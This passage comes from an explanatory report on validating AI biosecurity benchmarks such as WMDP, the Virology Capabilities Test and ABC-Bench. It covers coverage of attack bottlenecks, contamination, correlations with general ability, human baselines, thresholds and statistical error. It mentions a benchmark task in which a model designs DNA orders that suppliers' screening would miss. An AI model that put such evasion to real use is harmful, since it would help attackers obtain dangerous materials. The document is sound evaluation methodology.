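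Developers do not always run the whole test. Meta used only the 101 text-only questions out of 322, which left out the pictures of results that troubleshooting often involves looking at. A reviewer has to base the table on the questions the developer ran, not on the published description of the full test.

In ABC-Bench, published in June 2026, the model has to make something. It works as an agent, with tools such as a programming environment, on three tasks:

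- designing short pieces of DNA that a laboratory could order and join together
- writing a script for a robot that handles liquids
- designing DNA orders that suppliers' safety screening would miss

Software checks the result against fixed criteria, so nobody has to judge whether an answer merely sounds expert. For the robot script, the criteria include whether the code runs and whether it specifies the right reagents and volumes.

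*ABC-Bench* has narrow coverage, a drawback it documents unusually well. An appendix lists six capabilities that matter for biosecurity, with an example task for each. The three existing tasks fall under only two of the six, manipulating sequences and operating laboratory automation. The four with no task yet include purchasing materials and analysing data. Each existing task has up to ten variants, but these change only the details and add no new capabilities. SecureBio's team also concedes that an agent can largely complete all three tasks by writing code, and plans to test the other parts of the work more thoroughly. The screening task, for example, currently covers software checks but not the wider procedures that suppliers follow.

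### What developers disclose about coverage

Few developers publish enough for an outsider to build such a table. A June 2025 review by Ho and Berg for Epoch AI, a research institute, covered the biological tests of eight developers. xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not disclosed whether they had run any. Anthropic reported ten evaluations for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI reported four for its models o3 and o4-mini. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

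Almost none of the eight developers' tests covered physical skill or access to a laboratory. Anthropic's trial of how well people could plan to acquire a weapon may have touched on access, but its published description was too brief for Ho and Berg to be sure. They concluded that the test results made it plausible that models could enable amateurs to build bioweapons, but were not strong evidence of it. Because it was plausible, they thought Anthropic was largely right to switch on its stronger protections. Models have since scored much higher on the Virology Capabilities Test, but that test does not measure physical skill or laboratory access.

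Meta's 2026 report on Code World Model, a fairly small programming model that Meta released for anyone to download, is more explicit about gaps in its tests. It includes a table with rows for knowledge and experimental design, and columns for public tests, private tests of dual-use capabilities and private tests of high-risk ones. One cell contains only a dash, because Meta had no private dual-use test of experimental design. Meta also warns that its tests are "not comprehensive across all capabilities that could be enabling in real-world use".

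This table lists broad kinds of ability, not bottlenecks, so it doesn't show which steps towards an attack Meta left untested. The descriptions of two private tests are more specific. For one, experts identified the laboratory work involved in acquiring, producing and processing dangerous organisms and toxins, then wrote 300 questions about it. The other has 400 questions on laboratory protocols. Neither description mentions choosing a target, delivering a weapon or avoiding discovery, which are all among the nine categories from Ackerman's team. This comparison is useful but not fully independent, because the company Frontier Design Group worked on both Meta's tests and Ackerman's scheme.

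Meta concluded that releasing Code World Model was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe, because it scored no higher than similar models already available. This conclusion also depends on the tests covering the relevant capabilities, since a model can match similar models on every test and still be ahead of them on something nobody tested. Code World Model specialises in programming, but its biology tests were all question-and-answer, with software tools allowed in a few. Tasks like those in ABC-Bench would have been the natural addition. The model's unremarkable results on practical hacking tasks make it less likely that it is ahead of similar models in biology, although hacking is a different subject.

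### When outsiders cannot see the questions

The more closely a test question matches a bottleneck, the fewer people are allowed to read it. Questions about general virology can be posted on a website, but a question about the exact difficulty that stops attackers might teach one of them something. Its writers therefore keep it private, and outsiders have to rely on a description.

WMDP's developers made its questions public. They argue that private tests hold back research and examine so few routes to harm that a low score offers little reassurance about the others. They sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard, wrote questions only from the middle level and removed anything sensitive or subject to export controls. Anyone can check the questions for relevance, but the developers deliberately left out the most hazardous knowledge.

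Access to the Virology Capabilities Test is restricted. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), an assessment covering many models, lists lack of access to the test as a limitation. SecureBio published most of ABC-Bench's design but withheld the prompt for the screening task.

Ackerman's team published its categories and elements, so any reader can look for a missing category. Only vetted users can see the ordered task list and judge the individual tasks, because the list could serve as a "blueprint" for an attack. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team later wrote the test items, collecting more than 7,000 candidates and keeping 1,010 after removing duplicates and assessing whether each item could reveal uplift. The team linked the candidates to the task list from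 the start, so a reviewer with access would already have most of a table showing which tasks the items cover.

Meta replaced dangerous organisms with low-risk stand-ins that have similar properties. Questions about a stand-in are presumably safer for more people to read. But the reviewer then has to judge whether skill with the stand-in carries over to the real organism, which only someone who knows the real organism well can do. The sensitive information is now in the list that matches each stand-in to its dangerous counterpart.

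Secrecy does not explain every omission, because some of the missing details would not help an attacker. One example is the maximum score on a test for which Anthropic set a threshold at five times the performance of people with only the internet. Ho and Berg noticed that these people scored 25%, so the threshold, taken literally, would require a score of 125%, and Anthropic had not stated the maximum.

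A developer can describe coverage without revealing any questions by publishing the number of questions in each row, the rows that are empty, the raters' professions and the spread of their ratings. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting these evaluations, includes sample wording for developers to adapt. The sample names the threat model, identifies specialised laboratory technique as the barrier, and admits that the questions do not specifically include pathogens that people have used as weapons.

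A few vetted raters could check such a description by reading a sample of the questions and reporting their findings in an attestation. If they read 50 questions chosen at random from a large test and found all of them relevant, the reviewer could be about 95% confident that no more than 6% of the test was irrelevant. A purely random sample might miss a row with only a few questions, so the raters should draw some from every row. They would also need the full list of bottlenecks, because they could not tell from the questions alone whether the developer had left out a row.

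## Telling hazardous capability apart from general knowledge and test-taking skill

A model can pass a test made up entirely of troubleshooting questions by using exam technique, leaked answers or a broad knowledge of biology. To show discriminant validity, a reviewer has to rule out these other explanations. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), a review of SecureBio's work in 2025, describes the group's push to get its own tests beyond the question "does the model know biology".

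A reviewer can look for signs of exam technique and leaked answers in individual questions. General ability is harder to separate from hazardous capability, and doing so requires comparing different tests, models and groups of people.

### Hiding the question

The simplest check is to delete the question and show the model only the answer choices. With four choices, random guessing would score 25%. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of removing dangerous biology from training data, applied this check to the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP. Three openly available models scored 55%, 51% and 50%. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%.

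All three models chose the right answer to the same 405 questions, or 32% of the test. Using several models reduces the effect of luck, because one blind guesser would get a quarter of the answers right, but three independent ones would all be right on only about 20 of the 1,273 questions. O'Brien and colleagues set the 405 questions aside and kept the other 868 as a "robust" version. One of their own models scored 53% on the full test, but 73% on the discarded questions and 43% on the robust ones.

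Knowledge of the subject can also produce a good score without the question. One of the discarded questions asks what a particular influenza enzyme does. The right answer is the longest of the four, but it is also the only accurate description of the enzyme, so a virologist could pick it out without reading the question. The study's results suggest that knowledge mattered. Leaving the dangerous biology out of training would probably not have weakened exam technique, yet models trained without it scored between 49% and 57% on the discarded questions, compared with 73% for models trained with it.

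A reviewer should therefore treat such questions as ambiguous and report the score with and without them. People who are good at exams but know no biology could help sort these questions. If they can also pick the right answers from the choices alone, the wording gives the answers away. The test's writers can then make the wrong options as long and detailed as the right one, or replace them with true statements that don't answer the question.

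### Taking away the answer choices

Recognising an answer is easier than recalling it. In the essay *What Did We Actually Measure?*, the biochemist Batalis (2026) asks readers to name the capital of Laos, then asks again with London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane as options. Both versions give evidence of what a person knows about geography, but of different kinds. A novice whose experiment has failed has no list of possible causes to choose from, so open-ended questions are closer to the situation in most threat models.

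A reviewer who replaces multiple-choice questions with free answers removes one source of error but has to check for marking errors, because free answers are harder to mark. Specialists are slow and expensive, and software may reward an answer for sounding expert. RAND built an automatic grader for laboratory procedures written by 11 models. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the grader marked about as well as human experts in preliminary checks, but that a more rigorous study of its accuracy is needed.

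O'Brien and colleagues also used a method that needs no grader. They showed the model each question without the choices, so it could not compare them. They then calculated how likely the model was to produce each of the four answers, adjusted for length, and counted the likeliest as its choice. They dropped 197 questions that make no sense without a list, such as those asking which of the following is worst, and kept 1,076. Models that had never read the dangerous material scored at chance on this version, although they had scored about 34% on the robust multiple-choice questions. At least part of their margin above chance on the multiple-choice questions was therefore probably due to test-taking skill. The method requires access to a model's internal probabilities, which an outside reviewer may not have.

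SecureBio has revised its Virology Capabilities Test to make it more resistant to shortcuts. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both the original and the new version, VCT-v2, excluding questions it refused. It scored about three points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. If the model had relied heavily on shortcuts in the original test, its score should have dropped on the new one.

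This is good evidence that exam technique isn't the main explanation, provided the two versions are otherwise equally hard. If the revision also corrected confusing questions, the corrections might have raised the model's score by as much as removing the shortcuts lowered it. A reviewer with both versions could settle this by comparing the model's answers on each question SecureBio changed.

### Looking for the answers elsewhere

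A model's ability to answer a question is less worrying if anyone can look the answer up. To check this, the reviewer gives the questions to people without biology training, along with a search engine and a time limit. These people could probably answer part of WMDP. *The WMDP Benchmark* acknowledges that its questions on reconstructing viruses and on wider access to pathogens mostly test knowledge that someone with little skill could find through routine searches.

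The reviewer can also run the model with and without web search. In October 2026 OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's score on SecureBio's World Class Bio test from 61.6% to 59.2%. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) explains that the model could search the web when it got the higher score, while the models it was compared with could not. The difference is two or three answers on a test of 96 questions. Either the web does not contain most of the answers in a usable form, or the model had already learned what it could have found there.

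Search can matter much more for a weaker model. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models 1,000 new questions, each with a passage that contained the answer. The models that had not been trained on dangerous biology did well, so these scores mostly measured reading comprehension. Attackers can use search engines, so a score with search is relevant to the threat model. The reviewer needs scores with and without search to tell what the model learned in training from what it can find.

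The questions may also be in the training data, which evaluators call contamination. A model that has memorised an answer key can score well on any subject. WMDP has been public since March 2024, so newer models may have been trained on it. To address this, O'Brien and colleagues included Llama 3.3, whose training data reportedly end in December 2023. Memorised questions are therefore unlikely to explain its 55% score when shown only the answer choices.

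For a private test, a reviewer can search the web for sentences from the questions, or give the model the first half of a question and see whether it reproduces the rest word for word. Both checks can miss contamination, because the model may have learned from a paraphrase. Comparing scores on the old questions with scores on newly written ones is more informative. Suppose a new model scores 70% on the old questions and 55% on the new ones, while an older model, trained before either set existed, scores 40% and 38%. The older model's results suggest that the new questions are only about two points harder, so contamination is the likely cause of the other 13 points of the new model's drop.

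The safest questions are ones whose answers nobody has published. Worried about contamination, OpenAI took a step in this direction by building a computer security test from 20 recently disclosed software vulnerabilities. Its biology test, Bio-Probe, goes further by using unpublished results. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), seven academics supplied 21 results from experiments they had done in 2025 or 2026 and had not yet made public. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis.

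Memorisation is very unlikely to explain a good score on Bio-Probe, but chance might. If each result were a yes or no, and half the hypotheses were right, a model that guessed at random would have a 9% chance of getting at least 14 of the 21 right. The chance of getting at least 15 right would be below 5%. If most of the hypotheses turned out to be right, a model could also do well by always predicting success. OpenAI describes the test as exploratory, which seems fair for 21 results. It is meant to show whether a model could help researchers choose which hypotheses to test, so a high score could reflect general scientific judgement rather than anything specific to weapons.

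### Comparing tests across many models

None of these checks identifies a model that answers every question honestly from very broad knowledge. To identify one, the reviewer has to examine how scores on different tests correlate across many models.

The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out the standard approach in 1959. They argued that a test needs both *convergent evidence*, which is agreement with different tests of the same ability, and *discriminant evidence*, which is a lack of agreement with tests of other abilities. They recommended measuring at least two abilities, each by at least two methods, and putting all the correlations into one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. A correlation of 1 means that scores on two tests move together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

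A reviewer might measure virology troubleshooting and physics knowledge, each with a multiple-choice test and a free-answer test. The table gives invented correlations for three possible situations.

| Pair of tests | The tests work as intended | Exam technique dominates | General ability dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same subject, different format | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Different subject, same format | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
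| Different subject, different format | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

When the tests measure what they claim to measure, scores on the two virology tests correlate much more strongly with each other than with scores on the physics tests. When exam technique dominates, scores on the two multiple-choice tests correlate even though the tests cover different subjects. When general ability dominates, scores on all the tests correlate with one another. The correlation between the two virology tests is then 0.90, which is higher than when they work properly, so a developer who reported only that its biology tests correlated would seem to have excellent evidence. A reviewer can see the problem only by adding the physics tests.

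Physics is an easy comparison, because even a test of ordinary school biology should correlate with virology more than physics does. Comparing with harmless biology or a related skill would be harder and more useful. For example, Batalis notes that spotting errors planted in a protocol may overlap with troubleshooting, and the correlations would show how much. Chan and colleagues similarly want future studies to separately measure finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure.

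The best-known comparison of dangerous-capability tests with general ability is *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). It combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, common sense and medicine, into a single general score for each model. This score was chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, and it captured 71%. The paper then compared the models' rankings on this score with their rankings on WMDP.

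The correlations were 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for computer security. Ren and colleagues report them as negative because they count more hazardous knowledge as less safety. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 0.82 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams designed to measure much the same thing. The general tests correlated with one another at only 0.68 on average, although a combined score is less noisy than a single test and so tends to produce higher correlations.

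Ren and colleagues warn of the "jangle fallacy", assuming that two tests measure different things because they have different names. When scores on several other safety tests correlate highly with general ability, they take this as a sign that those tests largely measure general ability. For WMDP, they conclude instead that more capable models know more that someone could misuse. The correlation is equally consistent with both interpretations. The second depends on WMDP being a valid measure of hazardous knowledge, which a reviewer would be trying to find out.

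RAND's study found the same pattern when it tested 11 models on writing out laboratory procedures as well as answering questions. The models with better general reasoning scored higher. This makes it less likely that skill at multiple choice explains the whole link between general reasoning and scores, but it doesn't separate ability in biology from general ability.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than its predecessor on two of SecureBio's tests, the Virology Capabilities Test and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, but lower on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and World Class Bio. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports gains of nine percentage points on a test of scientific work at a computer and about five on a test of professional tasks. If SecureBio's tests measured only general ability, scores on all four should have risen. The mixed results hint that the tests measure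 something more specific, but they come from only two models, and small declines may be noise. OpenAI's two tests also involve long, multistep tasks, so the difference in format could partly explain why the results differ.

### Subtracting general ability

Two things can correlate simply because both depend on a third. Among children aged 4 to 16, those with bigger feet know more words, because older children have both bigger feet and larger vocabularies. If a researcher compares only children of the same age, the correlation should mostly disappear. A *partial correlation* makes this adjustment statistically. For AI models, the adjustment is for general ability instead of age.

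Suppose a reviewer has scores from two tests of hazardous biology, and they correlate at 0.90 across 20 models. Each test also correlates at 0.92 with a measure of general ability. If general ability were all that the two tests had in common, they would correlate at 0.92 × 0.92, or 0.846. The actual figure is slightly higher. The partial correlation compares this excess with the largest one possible:

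(0.90 − 0.92 × 0.92) ÷ √[(1 − 0.92²) × (1 − 0.92²)] = 0.0536 ÷ 0.1536 = 0.35

The correlation has fallen from 0.90 to 0.35, and even that is very uncertain. With 20 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.69, so the reviewer cannot distinguish the correlation from zero. With 33 models, the interval around the same result would only just exclude zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true partial correlation of this size, the reviewer would need about 64 models. In practice, the reviewer would need even more, because the calculation treats models as independent, while many are successive versions of one another or were trained on much the same data.

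The result also depends heavily on the starting figures. If each test correlated with general ability at 0.90 instead of 0.92, the partial correlation would be 0.47. At 0.95, it would be slightly below zero. No one measures general ability precisely enough to choose confidently between those values. An imprecise measure also removes too little of the effect of general ability, so some of the remaining correlation may still reflect it.

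A partial correlation clearly above zero would show only that the two tests share something besides general ability. That might be hazardous skill, harmless biology knowledge, or a similar question format. The reviewer can narrow this down by also adjusting for scores on a test of ordinary biology in the same format, though this requires more models.

The choice of models affects the result too. Ren and colleagues included models ranging from half a billion parameters to more than a hundred times that size. Almost any two tests would rank the smallest and largest of these in the same order. Comparing only models of similar strength would be a fairer way to check whether two tests measure different things, but few such models exist, and small differences between them are hard to measure.

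### When danger grows with general ability

If a model would help an attacker by reasoning well about unfamiliar problems, hazardous capability would rise with general ability, and a valid test of it would correlate strongly with general tests. A children's vocabulary test can be valid even though older children do better on it. On this argument, a correlation of 0.88 is to be expected, and a lack of correlation with general ability would be a reason to doubt the test.

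I think this objection is right about what correlations can prove.

 

A test that correlates highly with general ability may measure only that ability, or it may measure a real hazard that has so far grown at the same pace. If it measures only general ability, it provides no more information about danger than a general exam would. If it measures a real hazard, the score is a fair warning, and it would also show whether a safeguard meant to remove hazardous knowledge had worked. More correlations across ordinary models will not settle which is true. The reviewer needs examples where hazardous capability and general ability diverge, either in people with different training or in a model that has lost one and kept the other.

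### Comparing people with known expertise

If a test measures skill in practical virology, virologists should outscore equally able biologists in other fields. Psychologists call this check a known-groups comparison. If the two groups score the same, the test probably measures general biology knowledge or exam technique, even if its questions appear to be about virology.

Experts averaged about 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test. As Chan and colleagues note, these were virologists answering questions in their own areas. Their score shows that the questions are hard, but not that other biologists would find them harder.

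A reviewer could recruit 40 virologists and 40 other biologists with similar qualifications and give them the same questions, time and tools. If individual scores typically varied by about 10 points around each group's average, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 4 points, so a gap of 5 points would be just large enough to detect. The reviewer could also flag individual questions on which the virologists did no better.

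Virologists have more practice than non-virologists but also know more facts about viruses, so a gap between the two groups' scores would not show that the test measures troubleshooting. Comparing virologists who work at the bench with those who work mainly at a computer would come closer to showing this, since both know the subject but only the first group regularly has to rescue failed experiments. Neither comparison would isolate the hazardous part of virology, because nearly all virologists do harmless work.

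The result may also not carry over to AI, because a question that people can answer only after years of lab work may be answerable by a model that has read an obscure forum post. The test would then measure practical experience in people but what has been read in models. Comparing groups of people known to differ in skill can show that a test is worth using, but the reviewer still needs evidence from models.

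Reviewers can also compare a specialist biology model with a general one of similar overall ability, but they have to check that the specialist really had different training. For example, Infobae reports that OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6, released in October 2026 for biology and drug development, has the same weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) as GPT-6 Astra, and that OpenAI added no training for the biology version. GPT-Rosalind-6 still scored 78.3% on a test of biological risk knowledge, against 63.3% for GPT-6 Astra. The main difference was that GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions, compared with 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

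Dividing each score by the share of questions answered gives 86% for GPT-Rosalind-6 and 89% for GPT-6 Astra. These figures are approximate because OpenAI took the most common answer from 32 attempts, but the specialist's 15-point lead disappears, so that gap measured willingness to answer.

### Removing the hazardous training text

The most direct check is to remove the hazardous knowledge from a model and see which scores fall. If a test measures that knowledge, its score should drop while general scores stay the same. If the score barely drops, the test may be measuring general ability, although the removal may also have missed some of the knowledge.

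O'Brien and colleagues did this by training models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data they had filtered to remove text about dual-use biology. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The table compares the model trained on ordinary data with one of those trained on filtered data.

| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, robust questions | 43.2% | 33.9% |
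| MMLU, general knowledge in 57 subjects | 45.7% | 44.7% |
| PIQA, everyday physical reasoning | 76.6% | 76.7% |
| LAMBADA, predicting the last word of a passage | 51.9% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag, common sense | 55.2% | 55.8% |

Blind guessing would score 25% on WMDP, so the filtered model lost about half of its margin over chance. Its other scores barely changed, apart from a small gain on LAMBADA. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the training data themselves. It shows that WMDP measures something besides general ability, at least in small models.

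The filter might also have removed exam practice, since some of the deleted text could have contained multiple-choice questions. To check, the researchers trained both models further on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Each gained about two points on WMDP and the gap between them stayed the same, so lack of practice was not the reason for the filtered model's lower score.

In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately false biology to the training data, expecting it to lower WMDP scores further, but it often raised them. False statements cannot have taught the models correct facts, and the researchers suspect that the text made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit clues in the questions. If so, models can score higher on WMDP by learning how biologists write.

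It is also unclear how much of the missing text was hazardous. The filter began with keywords that the researchers took from documents WMDP's developers had collected to help remove the knowledge it tests from models. This shared origin makes a fall in the WMDP score more likely. The keywords included common words such as "pathogen", and during the main stage of training the filter removed every document containing at least two keywords, about 8% of the total. Much of that text must have been ordinary microbiology. The experiment shows that WMDP scores depend on this broad body of text, but it doesn't show whether they depend on the hazardous part.

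A reviewer could separate hazardous knowledge from general microbiology by training a third model with the hazardous text left in and a similar amount of harmless microbiology removed. If its WMDP score fell as far as that of the model trained without the hazardous text, the test would be measuring microbiology in general. It would also help if the people who chose the hazardous text had never seen the test.

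Suppressing knowledge in a finished model is cheaper than training a new model without it. WMDP introduced a suppression method that lowered scores on its own test while mostly preserving general scores. But suppression can damage more than knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics, and found that the treated models did badly on biology questions even when the answer was in the passage in front of them. Their low scores suggest that they could no longer handle the topic, so the scores are little evidence of whether the test measures knowledge.

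A developer that filters harmful material out of its training data could train two small models, one with the removed text and one without it, run all its biology tests on both, and give an outside reviewer the scores. This would cost far less than building a second copy of a leading model, which a developer is unlikely to do just for a test. No outside reviewer can retrain a leading model. Several developers already filter their training data, although O'Brien and colleagues found that none had published precise details of what they removed or how they judged the result.

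## What a score means: human baselines, thresholds and error

Even a test that measures only hazardous capability produces just a number. Calibration relates that number to people's scores, a threshold or a level of risk. Developers mostly use people's scores and thresholds. Few researchers have tried to estimate risk from test results, although decisions about safeguards ultimately depend on that risk.

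### Who the experts were

Ho and Berg report that the virologists who averaged about 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) had internet access and were given questions from their own sub-areas. Virologists working outside their specialities would probably have scored lower, and several specialists working together might have scored higher. A claim that a model is "above expert level" therefore means little unless the developer specifies which experts it means.

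The baseline also depends on the conditions people worked under. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report at least how much time people had and what resources they could use. Extra time, suitable tools and a cash reward for high scores all help people do their best. Someone on a flat fee has little reason to spend an hour on one question, and if people give up early, the baseline will be too low. This makes a model look more dangerous than it is, the opposite of the error from poor elicitation, which makes it look safer. A reviewer should therefore ask how long people spent on a typical question as well as what the time limit was.

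Small groups also give imprecise baselines. If ten experts averaged 22% and their scores typically varied by 10 points from that average, the margin of error on the average would be about 7 points. A model that scored 27% might be no better than the experts. Recent models have scored between 52% and 61% on the VCT, so sampling error in the baseline is unlikely to explain their lead.

A score that high shows that the model finds the complete answer to a written question about a failed experiment much more often than a specialist does. This is good evidence that a novice with such a question would get useful advice, but it does not show that the model could do a virologist's job. A virologist can also look at the cells, ask what the novice did and run another experiment to test a hunch. The experts' low average may also understate their competence. Ho and Berg note that the questions are so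 specialised that they approach the limits of expert consensus, and an expert who disagrees with the answer key for good reasons is still marked wrong.

Some evaluators rule out a dangerous capability when a model scores below the expert baseline. That makes sense if the threat model concerns experts, who would gain little from a weaker adviser, but less sense if it concerns novices with no expert to ask. If novices with only the internet scored 5%, a model that scored 15% could still help them, even if experts scored higher. For a threat model about novices, the reviewer also needs a novice baseline.

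### Choosing one answer or finding them all

The format of the questions can change a score as much as a new model does. OpenAI tested o1 and o3 on a version of the VCT with one correct answer per question, and both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested them in its recommended format, in which a model has to select every correct statement in a list and none of the wrong ones. In that format, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025).

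The virologists scored 22% on the harder version of the test, while o3 scored 59% on the easier one. Comparing those scores makes o3 look nearly three times as good as the experts, but on the same version it scored only twice as high. This mistake is easy to make because both versions have the same name. When Reed and colleagues added human scores to Google DeepMind's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, they warned readers that the virologists had taken the harder version and the model the easier one.

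The harder format also widens differences between test-takers, because one wrong judgement loses the whole mark. Suppose every question lists five statements and someone judges each one correctly 74% of the time. If the judgements are independent, the chance of getting all five right is 0.74⁵, or about 22%. The table shows the same calculation for the models. These figures are only illustrative, since real questions vary in length and judgements about the same experiment are probably related.

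| Test-taker | Score when every statement must be right | Implied accuracy on each statement |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 22% | 74% |
| o1 | 35% | 81% |
| o3 | 44% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 88% |

On these assumptions, GPT-5.5's all-or-nothing score is more than double the virologists', but its accuracy on individual statements is only 14 points higher. All-or-nothing marking is realistic if a single false belief would ruin a novice's next attempt, but accuracy on each statement matters more if the novice can try several suggestions and keep the one that works.

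Ho and Berg point out that models found it harder to select every correct statement than to write an answer in their own words, so a reviewer can't assume that questions without answer choices are the hardest. The human baseline and the model's score have to come from the same question format, and a developer that changes the format needs a new baseline.

### Where a threshold comes from

The threshold determines what decision follows from a score, so the reviewer should find out how the developer chose it and whether it did so before seeing the results. A developer that chooses the threshold afterwards can set it just above its model's score. A dated copy of the threshold, held by an outside party, would show that it was chosen first.

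In their 2025 review, Ho and Berg found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not specified clear thresholds for individual evaluations. Anthropic had, which let outsiders notice a problem with one of its thresholds.

Anthropic's bioweapon-planning trial for Claude Opus 4 had a fivefold uplift threshold. People with only the internet scored 25%, so reaching the threshold would have required a score of 125%. If the maximum was 100%, the largest possible uplift was fourfold, and a rule-out based on this threshold would have been guaranteed even for a model that guided everyone to a perfect plan.

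Anthropic also gave a "raw uplift" of 0.8. Ho and Berg suggest that this was the gain divided by the score with the model:

(125 − 25) ÷ 125 = 0.8

On that reading, the 0.8 is the same threshold written another way, so it doesn't solve the puzzle. They would find it more natural to subtract one score from the other, but an 80-point gain over a 25% baseline would require a score of 105%, also above 100%. The threshold makes sense if people could score more than 100%, for example by earning extra marks, but Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores.

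Readers also could not tell why Anthropic had set the threshold at five times. Anthropic wrote that it was unsure how uplift in an evaluation translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model. A reviewer would need to see that model to judge the threshold. This did not weaken protection in this case, because Anthropic switched on its stronger safeguards anyway.

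Any threshold expressed as a multiple has a related weakness, because it moves with the baseline. A fivefold uplift would require a score of 25% if the internet-only group scored 5%, and 100% if that group scored 20%. A developer could therefore make the threshold harder to reach by recruiting more capable people for the comparison group or giving them more time. With a very low baseline, a rise from 1% to 5% would count as fivefold even though nearly everyone still failed. Publishing the required score alongside the multiple would expose both problems, and the developer could check before the trial that a model could reach that score.

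### How much error a score carries

A test's questions stand in for many others that its writers could have asked. With a different set, the same model would have scored a little higher or lower. The *standard error* measures how large that variation typically is. For a test marked right or wrong, with a proportion *p* of *n* independent questions answered correctly, it is:

√[*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*]

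Anthropic's private test of bioweapons knowledge for Claude Opus 4 had 33 questions. If a model scored 70% on a test of that length, the standard error would be √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 33), or about 8 points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, about 16 points either way, so the model's underlying ability could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 86%. If the developer had set a threshold of 80%, a score of 70% on so few questions would not be enough to confidently rule out that the model had reached it. The developer would need a score of about 61% or lower.

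Longer tests reduce the error in a score, but slowly, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. A score of 70% on the VCT's 322 questions would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. A test needs nearly ten times as many questions to cut the error to about a third.

Running the same questions repeatedly is much less helpful. SecureBio's margin of 0.3 points for GPT-5.5 on the VCT came from at least ten runs, and it is far too small to include the effect of choosing different questions, which is about 5.5 points by the formula above. A reader who took 0.3 as the full margin would be much too confident about the model's ability on virology problems in general.

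Software that treats repeated answers to the same question as independent will understate the margin of error. Ten runs of a 33-question test produce 330 answers, and such a program will report a margin of about 5 points for a score of 70%. If the model gives the same answers every time, the true margin is 16 points, because the test still has only 33 questions. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing test results, warns that standard errors that account for repeated questions can be more than three times the ones evaluators typically report. The mistake seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software produces standard errors 40 to 60% too small, which means a reported margin of 5 points should be between 8 and 13.

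A comparison between two models can be more precise than either score if both models answer the same questions. Suppose an older model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and a newer one answers 70. If each had answered a different set of 100 questions, the 10-point gap would have a margin of error of 13 points, and the newer model might be no better. If they answered the same set, neither could have had easier questions, and the reviewer can look only at those where their results differed. Suppose the newer model solved 14 questions that the older one missed, and the older one solved 4 that the newer one missed. The gap is still 10 points, but the margin falls to 8, so the improvement is probably real.

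*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that evaluators publish the question-by-question differences whenever they compare models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) compared many pairs of models and found that evaluators can detect differences several times smaller if they pair the two models' answers to each question and average each model's answers over repeated runs. Pairing doesn't help when a developer compares a model with a fixed threshold, since a threshold has no answers to pair. It can help with a human baseline if the reviewer compares the model with each expert on the questions that expert answered.

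Sampling error may also partly explain the puzzle about o1 and o3. Reed and colleagues suggest that the single-answer version might have been too easy to separate the two models. However, with about 322 questions and without pairing the models' answers by question, the difference between two scores of 59% has a margin of error of nearly 8 points, so the newer model could have been several points better without the test detecting it. On the harder version, the 9-point gap is slightly larger than its margin of error. OpenAI had also used an earlier, slightly different set of questions. The models' answers to each question would help show how much of the discrepancy was due to chance.

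### Markers and ceilings

For free-text answers, the score also depends on who marks them. STREAM asks developers to report how often human graders agreed, or whether anyone checked an automatic grader against people or other graders. A raw agreement rate can flatter the graders. Suppose that two biologists each pass 80 of 100 answers and agree on 84. If they had passed answers at random at that rate, they would still have agreed on about 68, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

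(0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.50

An agreement rate of 84% sounds reassuring, but these graders achieved only half of the possible improvement.

Graders can also agree with one another and all be too generous. If an automatic grader passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 5% of right ones, a model that answers 20% of the questions correctly will score 27%, while one that answers 90% correctly will score about 87%. Adding questions won't fix this, because the grader will make errors at the same rates on the new ones. The developer can have experts mark a sample of the answers, estimate how often the grader makes each kind of error, and correct the score. The final result's margin of error should include the uncertainty in that correction.

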